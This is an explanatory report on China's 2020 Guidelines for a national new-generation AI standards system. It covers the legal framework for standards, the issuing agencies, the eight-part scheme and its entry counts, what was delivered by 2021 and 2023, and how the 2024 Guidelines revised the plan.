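# China's 2020 Guidelines for the National New Generation AI Standards System

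## What are the 2020 Guidelines, and why did China issue them?

The Standardization Administration of China's *Guidelines for the Construction of a National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Standards* (2020), or the 2020 Guidelines, are a government plan for the technical standards that China would write for artificial intelligence (AI). The Standardization Administration (SAC), which plans and approves national standards, issued them with four other central bodies in August 2020. A technical standard sets requirements for a product, a process or a vocabulary, such as how hard a blow a helmet must absorb or what format two machines use to exchange data. The 2020 Guidelines describe a standards system, which is a plan of all the standards a field should have and how they relate to one another. They do not set the requirements themselves. For example, they call for standards for testing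 a chip's performance and power consumption, but do not specify what result would pass.

The Guidelines divide the standards system into eight parts, from terminology to security and ethics. An annex splits these into 63 kinds of standard, by the count of SESEC (2020), a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting. SESEC also noted that the Guidelines don't list the standards China had already issued or was drafting, so readers in 2020 had to look elsewhere to find out how much of the planned system existed.

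### How China makes standards

The National People's Congress' revised *Standardization Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017), in force since 1 January 2018, sets the basic rules for standards. Only national standards can be mandatory.

| Kind of standard | Who issues it | Force |
|---|---|---|
| National, mandatory (prefix GB) | The State Council (China's cabinet) or a body it authorises | Binding |
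| National, voluntary (GB/T) | SAC | Voluntary; the state encourages use |
| Industry | The ministry in charge, which files the standard with SAC | Voluntary |
| Local | Provincial and some city authorities | Voluntary |
| Group | Associations, chambers of commerce, industry alliances | Members agree to adopt it, or anyone may take it up |
| Enterprise | A company, alone or with others | Covers the company's own products and services |

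SAC also approves guidance documents, which carry the prefix GB/Z. For example, the State Administration for Market Regulation (国家市场监督管理总局) approved 16 of them on 30 April 2026, the first on how to grade the intelligence of AI-equipped devices (*关于批准发布《人工智能终端智能化分级 第1部分：参考框架》等16项国家标准化指导性技术文件的公告*, 2026). The announcement lists SAC in brackets after the market regulator, and the two act as one authority on national standards.

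Mandatory standards cover only health, life and property, national security, the environment, and the basic needs of economic and social management. *Analysis of the National Standards Management System and Mechanism* (Che, Du and Pang, 2024) gives the example of GB 811-2022, on helmets for riders of motorcycles and electric bicycles. Nobody may make, sell or import a product that fails a mandatory standard. Companies may ignore a voluntary standard, but they must announce which standards they follow, and they bear civil liability if their products do not comply with those standards. The 2020 Guidelines deal with national, industry and group standards. Since industry and group standards are voluntary by law, much of what the plan called for could bind only companies that chose to follow it.

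Che and colleagues, who work at the China National Institute of Standardization, describe six stages in making a national standard under rules in force since March 2023. Anyone, including a private citizen, may suggest a standard. If it is voluntary, the members of a technical committee vote on whether to apply for a project. SAC assesses the application, invites public comment and adds the project to its plan. The committee then sets up a drafting group, collects comments on the draft and reviews the text at a meeting. Finally, SAC checks that the procedure was followed, numbers the standard and publishes it. For a mandatory standard, a ministry takes over the committee's role and may hire the committee as a technical adviser, but SAC still controls which projects enter the process and which standards come out of it.

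The final text of a voluntary standard must now be submitted within 18 months of the project's entry on the plan. In 2020 the aim was still 24 months, according to *2020年全国标准化工作要点* (2020), the year's work plan from SAC (国家标准化管理委员会). These timelines help explain why the Guidelines' target for 2021 was preparatory study, not finished standards.

A technical committee is an unincorporated body that SAC approves to plan, draft and review the standards of one field. Shenzhen's market regulator (深圳市市场监督管理局) says in *如何申报国家级 TC 委员*, a guide for would-be members, that a committee needs at least 25 members, drawn from producers, operators, users, consumers and the public interest. According to Che and colleagues, SAC has handed the management of about two thirds of the committees to ministries and to industry associations with administrative powers. Committees are therefore less independent of government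 than their mixed membership may suggest.

Two committees matter most for AI. TC260, which in 2020 was still called the National Information Security Standardization Technical Committee, drafts cybersecurity standards, including those on AI security. TC28/SC42, the AI subcommittee of the national information technology committee, drafts general AI standards. It held its founding meeting in Beijing on 6 August 2020, two days after the Guidelines came out. Huanqiu (环球网), in *全国信标委人工智能分委会成立大会暨第一次全体会议在京召开* (2020), reported that it had 48 expert members and 173 member organisations. The subcommittee started with a working group on foundations and four research groups, on models and algorithms, chips and systems, products and services, and trustworthiness. Its secretariat sits at the China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), a state institute under the industry ministry.

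The eighth part of the plan is usually called "security and ethics" in English, but "security" here also includes safety. The Chinese word, 安全, means roughly the absence of danger, whatever the source, while English separates safety (protection against accidents) from security (protection against attack). The law's clause on mandatory standards uses 安全 three times, for life and property, for the nation and for the environment, and the English translation has "safety", "security" and "safety" respectively. In the 2020 Guidelines, the word covers both the safe use of service robots and the protection of data.

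### Dates, issuers and legal force

The notice containing the Guidelines, 国标委联〔2020〕35号, is dated 27 July 2020. The issuers released it on 4 August, and it appeared on the central government's website on 9 August. Secondary accounts are less reliable on these details. China Banking News' *Cyperspace Administration of China Steps up Artificial Intelligence Ambitions* gives the date as 7 August and lists the internet regulator as the sole issuer.

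Five government bodies signed the Guidelines, according to the full text reprinted by Huanqiu (环球网) in *五部门印发《国家新一代人工智能标准体系建设指南》* (2020). None of them explained its own part in the notice, so their interests have to be inferred from their remits. The Standardization Administration of China (SAC) runs the national standards process. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates the internet, and the Guidelines include a branch on security and privacy. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) plans the economy, so the list of target industries would naturally concern it. The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) oversees research, and the Guidelines call for faster conversion of new technology into standards. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) probably had the most direct stake. It issues standards for its own industries, and the translation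 of the China Electronics Standardization Institute's (CESI) *Artificial Intelligence Standardization White Paper (2021 Edition)* (2021) describes CESI as MIIT's subordinate think tank.

The issuing agencies sent the notice to their provincial counterparts, the authorities for market regulation, cyberspace, development and reform, science, and industry. The addressees also included the "relevant" national technical committees, which the notice does not name, but no companies.

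In the notice, the five bodies issue the Guidelines to the addressees and ask them to implement the document conscientiously, which is the wording of an administrative instruction already in effect. AGORA's *National New Generation AI Standards System Construction Guide*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, nonetheless classes the document as proposed, "not yet enacted" and subject to change, with the date 5 August 2020. That label conflicts with the notice, and there was no later enactment step for the Guidelines to go through. The database's categories may suit bills better than administrative plans. The entry's summary is also machine-generated and marked as not reviewed by an editor. SESEC described the 2020 Guidelines as in force in January 2024, when MIIT published a draft of their successor for comment.

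Being in force does not make the Guidelines binding on industry. They are not one of the kinds of standard in the Standardization Law, and they contain no penalties. They are instructions to officials and committees about what to work on. Each standard they call for still had to be created through its own procedure.

### The reasons in the document

In the notice, the five bodies say they want to strengthen the "top-level design" of AI standardization (a common phrase in Chinese policy for planning the whole before the parts), promote research and standards-writing, and keep the industry growing in a healthy and sustainable way. In the opening paragraph of the Guidelines, they add that standards on ethics, security and privacy should take a leading role alongside the basic ones, and that the plan should coordinate national, industry and group standards. They include protection against harm,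 but their stated goal is an orderly industry.

By their own account, the Guidelines also carry out decisions of the Communist Party's leadership and the State Council. The key decision dates from July 2017, when the State Council (国务院) published *新一代人工智能发展规划* (2017), its plan for making China a leading AI power by 2030. The plan listed the standards system among the things that urgently needed improvement. It called for research on a framework of AI standards and for the gradual creation of standards on common foundations, interconnection, industry uses, cybersecurity and privacy. Much of this reappears in the eight parts of the 2020 standards system, and the Guidelines cite the 2017 plan by name as a basis for their choice of industries.

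The 2017 plan also called for China to have a first set of AI technical standards in place by 2020. The Guidelines set a comparable goal, an initial standards system, for 2023. The two goals are worded differently and may not be identical, but the work seems to have fallen behind the cabinet's schedule.

Coordination was the more immediate problem. Under the law, several ministries can issue industry standards and any number of associations can issue group standards, and by 2020 more than one body had proposed its own AI framework. CESI included one in a 2018 white paper. In December 2019, TC260 released a white paper compiled by 29 companies and institutions, with a framework for AI security alone (SESEC, 2020). At the founding of TC28/SC42, Guo Huanxin, a deputy director in the market regulator's standards department, said AI standards were very urgently needed. He said his agency had set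 up a national coordinating group and an expert advisory group for them, and had then issued the Guidelines with its partners. Gao Wen, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, made a technical case for standards at the meeting, arguing that common model formats and interfaces would make it possible to connect isolated computing resources and data.

SAC had already scheduled guideline documents for a range of technologies in its March 2020 work plan, including AI, blockchain, 5G, big data and the internet of things. The 2020 Guidelines look more like part of that series than a response to a particular event in AI.

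The Guidelines contain little about China's international aims, which other documents state more clearly. The text puts domestic needs first, "while also considering the international picture", and calls for more exchange and for Chinese and international standards that fit together. It sets no target for international standards. The State Council was more direct in 2017, when it said that companies should take part in international standards or lead them, and that Chinese standards should "go out" and bring Chinese AI products into foreign markets with them. In 2020, SAC planned to submit more international proposals, push for new technical bodies in the international organisations and get better at chairing them. Its open-ended list of fields for international cooperation included quantum computing and smart manufacturing but did not name AI. China has since pursued the aim in AI too. *我国牵头制定78项人工智能国际标准，涉及数据治理、人机交互等关键领域*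 (2026), published by Southern Metropolis Daily (南方都市报), reports that China now leads the drafting of 78 international AI standards. It is doubtful how much of that resulted from the Guidelines, given how little they say on the subject.

### What outside analysts infer

SESEC suggested that China issued the Guidelines to give the framework more authority, a motive the issuers do not mention. CESI had written its 2018 white paper under SAC's guidance, but readers still saw it as the work of a professional institute, so it could serve only as a general reference. In SESEC's view, the new framework refined CESI's version, and the signatures of five central regulators gave it the authority that the white paper had lacked. This seems right, because the July 2020 notice tells provincial authorities and technical committees to implement the Guidelines, an instruction that an institute could not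 give.

China Banking News's interpretation that the Guidelines reveal the CAC's growing ambitions in AI is less well supported, since it rests partly on the mistake about who issued them. The article also says the CAC wants China to "lead promotion" of the standards in manufacturing, finance and other sectors, but the Chinese phrase, 率先推进, means that the work should go ahead in these sectors first.

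## How do the eight parts divide up AI?

The Guidelines label the eight parts A to H and describe most of them as layers. Data, cloud services and sensors (part B) support the chips and software (C). General techniques such as machine learning (D) and specific fields such as speech and vision (E) build on these, and products and services (F) use all of them. Industry applications (G) are at the top, where each standard adapts the other standards to one industry's needs.

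Two parts are outside the layers. Basic general standards (A), on the left of the official diagram, support the rest by providing the agreed terms and testing methods they need. Security and ethics standards (H), on the right, apply to all the other parts and are meant to "establish a compliance system for AI", in the English translation of the plan by the Standardization Administration of China and its partners. In principle, a hospital standard on labelling scans (G) would use part A's vocabulary and part E's image formats, and follow part H's privacy rules.

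| Part | Subdivisions (with the number of entries where there is more than one) | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| A. Basic general standards | Terminology; reference architecture; testing and evaluation | 3 |
| B. Supporting technologies and products | Big data; internet of things; cloud computing; edge computing; sensors; equipment for storing and transmitting data | 6 |
| C. Software and hardware platforms | Smart chips; system software; development frameworks | 3 |
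| D. Key general technologies | Machine learning; knowledge graphs; brain-inspired computing; quantum computing; pattern recognition | 5 |
| E. Key specific fields | Natural language processing (4); intelligent speech (5); computer vision (3); biometrics; virtual and augmented reality; human-computer interaction (3) | 17 |
| F. Products and services | Robots; vehicles; terminals; services | 4 |
| G. Industry applications | Manufacturing; agriculture; transport; healthcare; education; business; energy; logistics; finance; homes; government; cities; public security; environmental protection; courts; games | 16 |
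| H. Security and ethics | Security and privacy protection (6); ethics | 7 |

### What parts A to G ask for

Part A includes standards for a common vocabulary, with definitions and examples, and for a reference architecture, which is a standard description of the components of an AI system and how they interact. Its testing standards would cover model quality and how to grade a product's intelligence, and would include a framework for assessing a company's AI capabilities.

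Part B covers the equipment and services that AI systems depend on. Little of this is specific to AI, and the Guidelines mostly call for standards that adapt it to AI. One example is a standard for pooling different kinds of processor in a data centre so that software can use them as a single resource. Another is a protocol for sending data between the cloud and edge devices, which process data close to where they collect it. The Guidelines also call for rules on data governance in "sensitive industries", but do not list these industries.

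Part C covers what a developer needs to run a model. For chips, the Guidelines call for standards for instruction sets, data exchange formats, and tests of performance and power consumption. For system software, they call for standards for compilers and for operator libraries, which are collections of the basic mathematical routines that neural networks use. They also call for a standard way to represent and compress a neural network, which would let a company train a model with one developer's tools and run it with another's. Gao Wen argued for a similar common model format at the founding of TC28/SC42.

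Part D covers techniques that many applications share. The machine learning standards would cover models, training data and evaluation. A knowledge graph stores facts as a network of things and the relations between them, and its standards would cover building one automatically and keeping it up to date. Standards for brain-inspired computing, which borrows from the workings of biological brains, would include a reference architecture and performance tests. The quantum computing standards would include some for "real-time quantum AI systems" that exchange information with their surroundings.

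Part E covers fields such as computer vision, language processing, biometrics and human-computer interaction. The English translation calls it "key niche technology", but the Chinese word translated as "niche", 领域, means "field". Many of the standards in this part are for data formats and interfaces. In computer vision, for instance, the stated aim is to make the stages of collecting, processing and recognising an image consistent and interconnected. Biometrics includes established methods such as fingerprints, faces, irises and voiceprints, and newer ones such as DNA and gait. Human-computer interaction includes eye tracking, facial expression recognition and brain-computer interfaces.

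In part F, the Guidelines call for standards on the safe use of service robots and the design of industrial robots that work alongside people. For vehicles, they call for standards on combining data from several sensors and on automated decisions and control. The entry on terminals focuses on mobile devices and their image recognition, facial recognition and AI chips.

Part G is the most uneven in detail. For agriculture, the Guidelines list data models that predict pest outbreaks, and for education, automated exam grading. For business, they list recommendation engines and "precision marketing models", and for courts, they call for a uniform format for trial data. The standards requested for public security (which here includes safety) cover video analysis, biometric recognition, and platforms for monitoring and early warning. The energy entry covers little more than basic concepts, definitions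 and evaluation indicators, apparently because the drafters thought this field still needed its own plan.

The parts also overlap. Standards for assessing the maturity of AI services appear in both A and F, AI chips in both C and F, and terminology in both A and the security branch of H. Facial recognition appears in E and F, and public security in G would use it too. Some of this overlap is intended, since G is supposed to refine the other parts. The duplicate request for service maturity standards is harder to explain, and the Guidelines don't specify which part should take precedence.

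### How many entries are there?

SESEC's count of 63 kinds of standard probably comes from the English translation of the annex, which numbers its rows from 1 to 63. But rows 32 and 33 are blank, so the annex has only 61 entries. The subdivisions named in the Chinese body text, as reprinted by 环球网 (Huanqiu), also add up to 61, so the blank rows probably don't stand for categories that the translator missed.

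Parts E and G have 33 of the 61 entries. Language and speech alone have nine, while all of part D has five. Speech has separate entries for equipment, processing, recognition, synthesis and interfaces, and the recognition entry is split further into topics such as dialect identification and dictation. Machine learning, by contrast, has a single entry covering supervised, unsupervised, semi-supervised, ensemble, deep and reinforcement learning.

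Ethics also has a single entry, although the opening paragraph of the Guidelines says that ethical standards should take a leading role. Security has six branches, which suggests that the drafters had a clearer idea of what a security standard would contain.

These counts show how finely the drafters divided each subject, not how many standards they planned or the money and staff each would get. One entry could lead to a dozen standards or to none. The counts also depend on the level of heading used. Only language, speech, vision, human-computer interaction and security have third-level headings. There are 45 second-level headings, of which part E has 6, part H has 2 and part G, on industry applications, still has 16. Industry applications therefore stand out at either level, while part E stands out only when third-level headings are counted.

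The guidelines may cover speech in so much detail because China already had experience with speech standards. It published national specifications for Chinese speech recognition and synthesis systems in 2007. Eight of the 31 AI standards that CESI listed as urgently needed in its 2018 white paper were about speech.

Detailed headings did not guarantee good coverage, however. In *Research on Standardization of Technologies in China's Intelligent Voice Industry*, Xie, Wang and Huang (2024) of the Guangdong Institute of Standardization followed the Guidelines to sort the national, industry and group standards for speech that were then valid. They concluded that work in the field was maturing, but that updates lagged, the standards covered a limited range and the organisations involved did not cooperate enough. Their study shows that the scheme can serve as a checklist for finding gaps.

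### One product in all eight parts

A smart speaker shows how the scheme works for a single product. Suppose someone across the room asks the speaker to dim the lights. The microphones that pick up the request could come under the sensor standards of part B. The speaker then has to work out where the voice is coming from (sound source localization), reduce the background noise (speech enhancement) and detect when the person has stopped talking (speech endpoint detection). Part E calls for standards on each of these steps. It also covers recognising speech from a distance (far-field speech recognition) and the language processing that turns the words into a command.

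Some of this work happens on the device. Part C would supply performance and power tests for its chip, and a standard for compressing the neural network to fit. If the speaker sends the recording to a data centre instead, the link would follow a cloud-to-edge protocol from part B. Part D's machine learning standards cover the speech model's training data and evaluation. If the user asks a factual question, the system might look up the answer in a knowledge graph, which part D also covers. The spoken reply also comes under part E, which has separate topics for speech synthesis with and without an internet connection.

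To dim a lamp from another manufacturer, a smart speaker needs the smart home standards in part G, which cover connecting devices quickly and controlling them through the cloud. Part A provides the vocabulary for all the standards and a way to grade the speaker's intelligence. In part F, the entry on terminals is mainly about mobile devices, so the speaker fits better under the entry on services, which includes the kind of speech and language services it relies on. Only part H mentions smart speakers by name, listing them with smart door locks as products that could get their own security standards.

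A manufacturer would have to consult many standards for one inexpensive smart speaker. The Guidelines do not assign the entries to particular committees, so they leave open who would make sure that the standards for the speaker's chip, voice and security agree. The 2018 white paper included a guide to evaluating smart speakers in its list of urgent standards, which was a simpler approach to part of the problem.

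### How the scheme differs from the 2018 framework

That white paper divided AI standards into six parts. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, translates them as foundational, platform/support, key technical, products and services, applications, and security/ethics. The 2020 scheme reaches eight by splitting two of these:

| 2018 white paper | 2020 Guidelines |
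|---|---|
| Foundational | A. Basic general standards |
| Platform/support | B. Supporting technologies and products; C. Software and hardware platforms |
| Key technical | D. Key general technologies; E. Key specific fields |
| Products and services | F. Products and services |
| Applications | G. Industry applications |
| Security/ethics | H. Security and ethics |

The contents changed less than the number of parts suggests. Both documents list the standards for service robots, from hardware interfaces to cloud platforms, in almost the same words. The white paper had already placed applications at the top, and security and ethics across all the other parts. This supports SESEC's view that the five bodies refined CESI's framework rather than starting again.

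The white paper discussed seven key technologies: machine learning, knowledge graphs, language processing, human-computer interaction, computer vision, biometrics, and virtual and augmented reality. All except knowledge graphs had their own headings in its standards framework. The Guidelines gave knowledge graphs a heading and added brain-inspired computing, quantum computing and pattern recognition. They no longer list data separately among the foundations, but cover it under big data and machine learning.

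The Guidelines list 16 industries, up from the 12 discussed in the white paper. They add education, business, energy, public security and games, and no longer list elder care separately, even though they name it among the sectors where standards should advance first by 2023. Anyone working on elder care standards would have to look under healthcare or smart homes, or work without an industry heading.

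The stated purpose of the security and ethics part also changed. In 2018, it was to provide security standards and support the development of AI. The 2020 wording mentions a compliance system, which implies that companies would have requirements to meet, although the Guidelines themselves impose none.

The older document was more useful to a standards-writer in one respect. According to CSET, its appendices list China's 200 existing and planned AI standards as of January 2018. Most have a number and all have a status, but none are on ethics. The Guidelines replaced this list with general descriptions of what each category should contain.

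### What AI looked like in 2020

The categories describe AI mainly as a set of separate abilities that companies build into products. For language processing, for example, the Guidelines ask for standards at each stage of a conventional program's work. Written Chinese has no spaces between words, so the program first has to decide where each word begins and ends, which is called word segmentation. It may then label the parts of speech, analyse the grammar, work out the meaning, and answer a question or translate a sentence. The Guidelines also ask for standards for "semantic libraries", which store meanings in a form that programs can use.

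The scheme does not mention large language models, which are neural networks trained on very large amounts of text. A single one can translate, answer questions and summarise without separate programs for segmentation and grammar. The closest entries are word vectors (lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words), automatic question answering and machine translation. Generated media appear under speech synthesis and image synthesis. The translation of the guidelines pairs both with "differentiation", which presumably means telling synthetic material from real recordings and pictures.

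The omission is understandable. GPT-3 showed how many tasks a large language model could take on, but OpenAI published its paper on the model only in May 2020, two months before the date of the Chinese notice. Standards also tend to follow products, and few companies were then selling products based on such models.

But the guidelines also include technology that was not yet mature, such as quantum computing. Real-time quantum AI systems were a distant prospect in 2020, and there were no competing products that needed compatible interfaces. The State Council's 2017 AI plan had listed quantum AI processors and real-time quantum AI systems as research goals in nearly the same words. The entry therefore probably reflects official research priorities more than industry demand for a standard.

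Large language models would also have been hard to place in the scheme. It puts general techniques in part D and their uses in language, speech and vision in part E, on the assumption that developers use a general method to build a separate system for each field. A large model is a general technique that performs many of the tasks in part E directly, and newer models handle images and speech as well as text. A standard for such a model could reasonably go under machine learning, semantic processing, question answering or smart services. The 2024 Guidelines have seven parts, according to Science and Technology Daily's *National Industrial Standards for AI* (2025). CSET's translation shows that they do cite the rapid development of large models as a reason for improving the standards system.

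## What was to come first, was it delivered, and what changed in 2024?

The Guidelines set targets for 2021 and 2023. By 2021, officials and committees were to settle the overall design of AI standardization, study the rules for building the system, and clarify how its standards relate to one another. They were also to complete pre-research on more than 20 key standards, meaning the preparatory study done before the Standardization Administration of China (SAC) approves a drafting project. SAC and its partners gave general techniques, specific fields and ethics as example areas for these standards, but did not list the standards themselves. These areas contain 23 of the plan's 61 entries, so the target amounted to roughly one standard per entry in those areas.

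The 2020 guidelines called for China to have an initial AI standards system by 2023, focused on data, algorithms, systems, services and other urgent needs. Standards were to advance first in ten sectors: manufacturing, transport, finance, security, homes, elder care, environmental protection, education, healthcare and justice. The guidelines also called for a platform to test and verify AI standards and offer its services to the public.

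The only number of standards in these targets is "more than 20". The rest is vague, especially "initially established", which could describe a handful of standards or several hundred.

### Did "urgent use first" set real priorities?

"Urgent use first" (急用先行), one of eight principles in the Guidelines, means that committees should write the standards industry needs soonest and fill in the rest of the plan later. But the Guidelines do not rank the 61 entries or give them individual deadlines. The stated focus for 2023 is data, algorithms, systems and services, which covers almost any AI standard.

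The list of ten sectors is more selective. It leaves out seven of the 16 industries in part G: agriculture, business, energy, logistics, government, cities and games. This conflicts with the detailed text, which tells committees to "urgently formulate" standards for agriculture and business and to "urgently unify planning" for energy.

A clearer set of priorities appeared a year later, in CESI's *Artificial Intelligence Standardization White Paper* (2021). It named ten standards to promote in the near future:

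- adapting deep learning frameworks (the software that developers use to build and train neural networks) to different hardware
- dividing AI processors into virtual units that several users can share
- testing the performance of AI servers
- assessing the risks of AI products
- specifications for machine learning systems
- computing resources for AI platforms
- the maturity of a company's AI services
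- labelling data
- machine learning that protects privacy
- representing and compressing neural networks

Four of these are about computing hardware and how software uses it. None is for a particular industry, although the Guidelines list ten lead sectors. The institute seems to have put shared technical foundations first, which is reasonable, though the Guidelines did not set that priority.

Hardware was still a priority at the end of 2023. SESEC's *The Plenary Meeting of SAC/TC28/SC42 Artificial Intelligence* (2023) explains that TC28/SC42 prioritised compatibility between AI hardware and software because China was promoting domestic chips, servers and frameworks. Members had discussed merging the AI work with a separate standards programme for domestic information technology, but did not agree on it. The urgency of this compatibility work came from industrial policy, and the Guidelines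 provided a category for it.

There is still a good case for a broad plan. Many bodies write standards, and a complete map helps each of them see where a proposal fits and what is missing. CESI described the system as a basis for approving projects over the following two years and for drawing companies into the work. To avoid contradicting existing plans for robots, connected vehicles and smart manufacturing, the drafters reviewed those plans and referred to them directly where the subjects overlapped.

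Ranking the entries would also have been risky. CESI warned that the need for standards could change rapidly and that the system did not represent the future direction of the technology. Large language models soon changed which standards were needed. A strict ranking from 2020 might have committed the committees to years of work on speech recognition and word segmentation. This risk justifies leaving the priorities open, but it also means that "urgent use first" was mainly an instruction to set priorities.

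### What existed by 2021

The overall design target was the easiest to meet because the Guidelines already contained most of that design. CESI's July 2021 white paper kept the eight parts and added an "other" category to each.

There seems to be no public accounting for the pre-research target. Neither the names of the 20 standards nor a report on their completion appears in the white paper or in SESEC's accounts of the committee. The best indirect evidence is an appendix to the white paper, which lists 215 AI standards with the status of each. Counting the entries gives:

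| Status in July 2021 | Entries |
|---|---|
| Issued | 162 |
| In drafting or review | 43 |
| To be developed | 10 |

The 43 entries in the middle row all have project numbers, so they were past the pre-research stage. Only the ten still "to be developed", half the target number, clearly count as pre-research. But the committees may have studied other standards that CESI did not list, and some of the 43 could have started as pre-research after the Guidelines came out. The target may have been met, but outsiders cannot verify whether it was.

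The 162 issued standards are not evidence of delivery either, because 147 of them are dated 2019 or earlier, before the Guidelines came out. The oldest is a vocabulary from 2001. Five standards also appear twice in the list, under different headings. CESI mostly sorted existing standards into the new scheme, which was useful because the Guidelines had not done so.

The sorting exposed large gaps. Biometrics had 32 entries and smart cities had 23, while all of part B (supporting technologies) had three. Brain-inspired computing, quantum computing and pattern recognition had none. The only entry under ethics was a draft group standard for assessing AI risks.

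Coverage of the ten lead sectors was also thin. Manufacturing, transport and healthcare had entries under their own headings, and homes had only one. Finance, education, environmental protection, courts and public security had none. These counts may understate the work in some sectors, because CESI filed a framework for smart campuses and a standard on sewage treatment under smart cities. Smart cities had more entries than any lead sector, although they were not one of the ten.

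### What TC28/SC42 delivered by the end of 2023

TC28/SC42 was responsible for most of the new general standards. It set up five groups in August 2020 and later expanded to eight, which SESEC lists as automated driving, chips and systems, products and services, computer vision, trustworthiness, basic standards, models and algorithms, and knowledge graphs. These groups did not correspond one-to-one with the eight parts of the Guidelines, and none was specifically for ethics, quantum computing or brain-inspired computing.

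Companies had leading roles. Huawei headed the chip group, with the AI company Yitu and CESI as deputies, according to SESEC's *Brief introduction to the Chip and System Research Working Group*. SESEC's *Brief introduction to the Model and Algorithm Working Group* names Wu Wenjun of Beihang University as that group's leader, with deputies from Baidu and Megvii. This gave the committee access to the people who build the technology, but it also let the companies shape the tests their own products would face.

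Undated profiles of the groups, apparently written in 2021 or later, show that much of the work was still at an early stage. SESEC's *Brief introduction to the Basic Standards Working Group* lists a national AI vocabulary among the group's achievements, but under a project number, which suggests that SAC had not yet published it. The group was still working on the national standard for AI management systems, and three of its other four current tasks were international standards. The chip group's listed achievements included a 2021 server testing standard, but this was a group standard rather than a national one.

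The closest thing to an official tally at the 2023 deadline comes from the subcommittee's meeting in Xi'an on 22 December of that year. SESEC reported these figures:

| Stage in December 2023 | National standards | Industry standards |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 5 | None listed |
| In drafting or study | 11 | 12 |
| Awaiting project approval | 9 | 3 |

These figures apparently cover only the subcommittee's own work and exclude group standards. The five national standards probably included the vocabulary. Five is a modest number for three years of work, but SAC's target for producing a final text was 24 months, so few projects started after August 2020 could have finished much earlier.

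Some standards can be followed from one stage to the next by comparing the white paper with SESEC's accounts of the 2023 meeting and of a later one, in SESEC's *Report on SAC/SC42 Plenary Meeting 2025* (2025):

| Subject | July 2021 | December 2023 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing resources for AI platforms | National standard in drafting | Published in 2022 | Published |
| Framework for knowledge graphs | National standard in drafting | Published in 2022 | Published |
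| Testing AI servers | Group standard in drafting | Group standard published; national one in drafting | National standard published in 2025 |
| Evaluating deep learning algorithms | Group standard published | National standard in drafting | National standard published in 2025 |
| Sharing AI processors | Planned | Group standard published; national one in drafting | National standard published in 2025 |

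The two national standards that were ready by 2023 have project numbers from 2019, so drafting had begun before the Guidelines. The national testing standards missed the deadline, but the delay mattered less because companies could use the group standards in the meantime. The IEEE, an engineering association, also made the server tests an international standard in 2022, three years before the national version.

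It is harder to judge whether the testing platform was delivered. CESI was still recommending a public service platform for AI standards in July 2021. By the end of 2023, China had AISBench, a tool that measures the performance of AI servers across different processors, frameworks and operating systems. SESEC says that Huawei, Inspur, Sugon and Nvidia, among others, worked on the standard behind it. AISBench came out of the standards work, but it covers only AI servers. SESEC does not present it as the platform that the Guidelines promised, and that target does not seem to have been fully met.

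There seem to be no published figures for the ten lead sectors, partly because of how SAC divides the work. If SAC decides that a standard mainly concerns the use of AI in an industry, the committee can only propose it as an industry standard, not a national one. The results are therefore scattered among ministries. TC28/SC42 had two new working groups in 2023, one for medical uses, led by the National Health Commission, and one for smart living, so the subcommittee was still organising the work in these areas when the deadline arrived.

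China had an initial system by the end of 2023, if older standards and unfinished projects count. But the subcommittee was already helping MIIT revise the plan. According to SESEC, large models had changed the industry so much that the old system no longer properly guided future standards.

### The 2024 Guidelines

The revised plan, MIIT's *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024), or the 2024 Guidelines, is dated 5 June 2024 and appeared on the central government's website on 2 July. MIIT issued it with CAC, NDRC and SAC. MIIT moved from last among the five issuers in 2020 to first, while SAC moved from first to last. The science ministry, MOST, was no longer an issuer. The document gives no reason for this, but its full title refers to the AI "industry", which fits MIIT's remit better than MOST's. MOST was still active in the field in late 2023,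 when TC28/SC42 was helping it with ethical guidelines for AI research.

The drafters changed less than the issuers. CESI had led the work on the 2020 system, and Huanqiu (环球网) describes Dong Jian, who was a department head at CESI, as a main author of the 2024 Guidelines. Dong had been secretary-general of TC28/SC42 at its founding meeting in 2020. MIIT also announced plans for its own AI committee, with a secretariat at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. SESEC says this committee will write industry standards. That gives MIIT more control over a type of standard it could already issue, and adds another body for TC28/SC42 to coordinate with.

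The new plan has seven parts:

| 2020 Guidelines | 2024 Guidelines |
|---|---|
| A. Basic general standards | A. Basic general standards |
| B. Supporting technologies and products; C. Software and hardware platforms | B. Basic support |
| D. Key general technologies; E. Key specific fields | C. Key technologies |
| F. Products and services | D. Products and services |
| Manufacturing, as one entry in part G | E. Empowering new-style industrialization |
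| G. Industry applications (the other industries) | F. Industry applications |
| H. Security and ethics | G. Security and governance |

Large models had blurred the line between general techniques and their uses in language, speech and vision, and merging the two technology parts removed it. Large models now have their own heading, with standards for training, deployment, evaluation and generated content. Other new headings cover AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence), embodied AI (AI that acts through a physical body, such as a robot's) and digital humans. Brain-inspired computing, quantum computing and pattern recognition, which had no standards in CESI's 2021 list, no longer have headings. Some overlap remains because large language models also appear under language processing and speech.

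The industrialization part shows the clearest change in priorities. It covers manufacturing from design and pilot testing to marketing and management, and calls for specific standards for raw materials, consumer goods and equipment. MIIT added this part after the public consultation on the draft, according to SESEC. A single sentence covers the other industry applications, naming 11 fields. It omits homes, courts and public security, which were all lead sectors in 2020. Elder care appears mainly as a requirement that mobile devices be easy for older people to use.

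The 2024 Guidelines also replaced most of the vague goals with numbers. By 2026, China was to write more than 50 new national and industry standards and take part in at least 20 international ones. More than 1,000 companies were to promote and implement standards. These targets are easier to check than the 2020 goals, although they measure activity more than quality.

In practice, the 2024 Guidelines replaced the 2020 Guidelines as the current plan, and SESEC calls them an overhaul of the previous version. But their text neither mentions nor repeals the 2020 Guidelines, and the two documents have different titles and issuers. The lack of an express repeal matters little to companies, because neither document binds them.

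### The totals in 2026

By late 2026 the reported totals had grown considerably, but they do not form a consistent series:

| Date | Reported total | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | 215 | National, industry and group standards, including drafts and plans |
| December 2023 | 5 | Published national standards, apparently from TC28/SC42 alone |
| July 2025 | 136 | 83 national and 53 industry standards, all published |
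| August 2026 | Nearly 200 | "Key" AI standards |

The increase from 5 to 83 national standards between 2023 and 2025 cannot all be new work by the subcommittee. The five working groups that gave figures at the July 2025 meeting had about 19 published national standards between them. The 83 probably include older standards or those of other committees. The 2026 total is lower than the 2021 total, which included drafts, plans and much older work on biometrics and smart cities.

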